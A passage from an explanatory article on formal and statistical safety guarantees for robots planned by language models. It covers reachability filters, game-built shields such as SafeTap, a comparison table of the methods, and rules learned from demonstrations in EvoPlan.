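The simulated robot had no collisions in any configuration, and a small real car also reached its goal between several boxes. The calculation took 0.04 seconds for three obstacles and three moves, and 0.22 seconds for five obstacles and ten moves. GPT-4o was slower, supplying at most 1.5 plans per second. Because the check covers several moves ahead, the robot could pass within 10 cm of an obstacle. Another filter, which checked one move ahead, had to keep the robot 50 cm away and still allowed some collisions.

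Hafez and colleagues do not report how many runs they made or how often the robot reached its goal. The success rate matters because the fallback is to stop. If the language model keeps proposing plans that the software cannot repair, the robot stands in the corridor indefinitely, which still satisfies the theorem.

### Shields and the game behind them

Some safety requirements concern more than positions. A legged robot might have to walk slowly on slippery ground, avoid galloping on steep slopes, and not jump when its battery is low. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) expresses such requirements in temporal logic and uses software to build a shield from them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates spoken-style commands into a 17-bit code for gait, speed, turning, crouching and jumping. Sensor readings form a 20-bit code for terrain, slope, obstacles, wind, battery and disturbances. At every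 step, the shield receives both codes and either passes the action on or replaces it.

The software builds the shield by solving a game between the robot and its surroundings. In each round the surroundings choose the sensor readings, and then the robot chooses an action. The surroundings win if the robot ever breaks the rule. If the rule forbids something, the software can work backwards from the states that break it. It marks those states as lost, then marks every state from which the surroundings can make a move that leaves the robot only lost states to move to. It repeats this second step until there are no more states to mark. From any unmarked state, the robot can obey the rule forever, whatever the surroundings do. The shield allows an action if it leads to an unmarked state and otherwise substitutes one that does.

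For example, suppose a robot walks along a corridor where any tile may turn out to be wet. Its speed ranges from 0 to 15, can fall by at most 2 per step, and must not exceed 3 on a wet tile. A robot at speed 6 on a dry tile has broken no rule, but if the next tile is wet, it can only slow to 4. The shield must therefore rule out speeds of 6 and above on dry tiles, even though the rule only limits speed on wet ones. At speed 5 the robot can always slow to 3 in time, so if the language model proposes speed 8 on a dry tile, the shield reduces it to 5.

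A designer who knows more about the surroundings can build a less restrictive shield. If the sensors always report a wet tile one step in advance, the robot has two steps to slow down, so the shield can let it walk at speed 7. But if the warning comes too late even once, the robot steps onto the wet tile at speed 5 and breaks the rule. SafeTap can include such assumptions, for example a limit on how quickly the slope changes.

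Rodríguez and Sánchez tested the shield on four simulated robots, each in 120 scenarios of 1,000 steps. Without the shield, the robots broke the rules 495 times under human commands and 560 times when a language model planned the mission, about once per 1,000 steps in both cases. When another model explained each of the shield's corrections to the planner, the planner's unshielded violations fell to 356. With the shield, the robots broke no rules in any setting. The shield took about 0.1 milliseconds per step.

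The zeros follow from the construction as long as the simulator and the shield use the same codes, so they mainly show that the software works. They don't show whether the rules keep a robot upright. In tests with odd commands such as "Let's dance like a kangaroo", the robots had 104 episodes of instability without the shield, but the paper doesn't give the number with the shield. The shield also hasn't been tested on a physical robot, where a sensor might report a wet tile as dry.

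Rodríguez and Sánchez do not report how often the robots completed their tasks, so the shield's effect on task success is unknown. In their tests with odd commands, the shield replaced about 7% of actions and the average speed fell by about a third, from 10.95 to 7.08, which is enough to make a robot miss some deadlines. If these speeds are on the 0-to-15 scale, replacing 7% of actions for one step each could lower the average by only about 1 level, so either the corrections slowed the robots for longer than one step or the two figures measure different things.

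### Statistical and worst-case guarantees side by side

| Method | Event covered | Main assumptions | If the assumptions fail | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | The prediction set contains the correct option in at least a fraction 1 − α of scenarios | New scenarios are exchangeable with the calibration set | Coverage can fall without any visible sign | Labelled scenarios, requests for help |
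| Repeated testing | The whole system fails in at most a fraction u of scenarios, with stated confidence | Independent runs, same source of scenarios, unchanged system | The true failure rate can exceed u | About 3/u runs without a failure |
| Search on a map | The route crosses no mapped obstacle | Accurate map, robot stays on the route | The robot can hit whatever the map omits | With hints, longer routes and sometimes longer searches |
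| Reachability analysis | The robot touches no detected obstacle | Correct noise limit, enough recorded data, static obstacles, working brakes | The robot can leave the calculated set | Rejected plans, stops, computing time |
| Shield | The robot never breaks the formal rule | Correct sensor readings, surroundings within the model, actions take effect | The robot can break the rule, and no safe action may remain | Lower speed, replaced actions, work on the rules |

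The statistical methods can cover events that nobody knows how to define formally, such as the robot picking up the right bowl, because a person can label examples. The worst-case methods also protect the customers across a narrow bridge, but only from violations that an engineer has described in terms of maps, distances or rules.

Anyone who asks how likely the assumptions are to hold turns a worst-case guarantee back into a probabilistic one:

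P(violation) ≤ P(at least one assumption fails).

If the noise exceeds its limit on one trip in 1,000 and the other assumptions always hold, the robot violates the requirement on at most one trip in 1,000. A developer has to drive the robot to measure how often the noise exceeds its limit, but this is a test of the wheels and floors, not of the language model's plans. A new model may send the robot over different floors, so the developer should check that the limit holds there too. If it holds for every command and floor the robot can meet, the developer doesn't have to test the new model's plans for collisions.

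### Goals that have no formal rule

One objection to shields is that people's requests rarely fit into a formula. "Don't crowd the other visitors" has no agreed meaning in metres, and "tidy up the way I like it" is even harder to formalize. If a shield can enforce only formal rules, it might prevent the errors that are easy to describe but not the common ones.

A wrapper such as a shield doesn't need a formula for the goal. However the language model interprets "tidy up", the shield enforces the same few prohibitions. Engineers can write these once, because they don't depend on the task or the user's wording. A language model can translate the user's own requirements into temporal logic with a bounded error rate, but the guarantee is then no stronger than that bound allows.

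Software can also learn some unwritten rules from examples. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) extracts a formula from recordings of people steering robots along pavements. The formula has 17 clauses, all of which must hold at all times. One requires a clearance of at least 48 cm, and another raises this to 60 cm when fewer than three people are nearby. The recordings contain only acceptable behaviour, so the researchers create bad examples by altering them, for instance by making the robot crowd someone. The formula caught 46% of the hardest kind of violation when these altered recordings were used, and none when they were not.

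Nukapotula and colleagues also extracted traffic rules from driving logs and used them to shield a driver built on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. In simulation, collisions fell from 14 to 4 and all infractions from 20 to 7. The driving score rose from 63.0 to 65.6, which suggests that a shield need not reduce task success much. But the score also rewards fewer infractions, so it might have risen even if the driver made somewhat less progress.

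Four collisions remained because this shield predicts the next five steps for each possible action instead of solving a game. When the chosen action would break the formula near a vehicle or pedestrian, the shield picks the action with the best margin, which may still break the formula. The prediction may also be wrong. Even a perfect shield would enforce only the formula the software had learned. How often that formula agrees with what people consider polite is a statistical question that requires labelled examples from the place where the robot will work.

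Such rules cannot prevent some errors. A shield can keep metal out of the microwave if the robot's sensors recognise metal, and a search algorithm can keep the robot from hitting the table. But if there are two plastic bowls on the counter, both methods will let the robot take either one, so it still has to ask which one the user meant.
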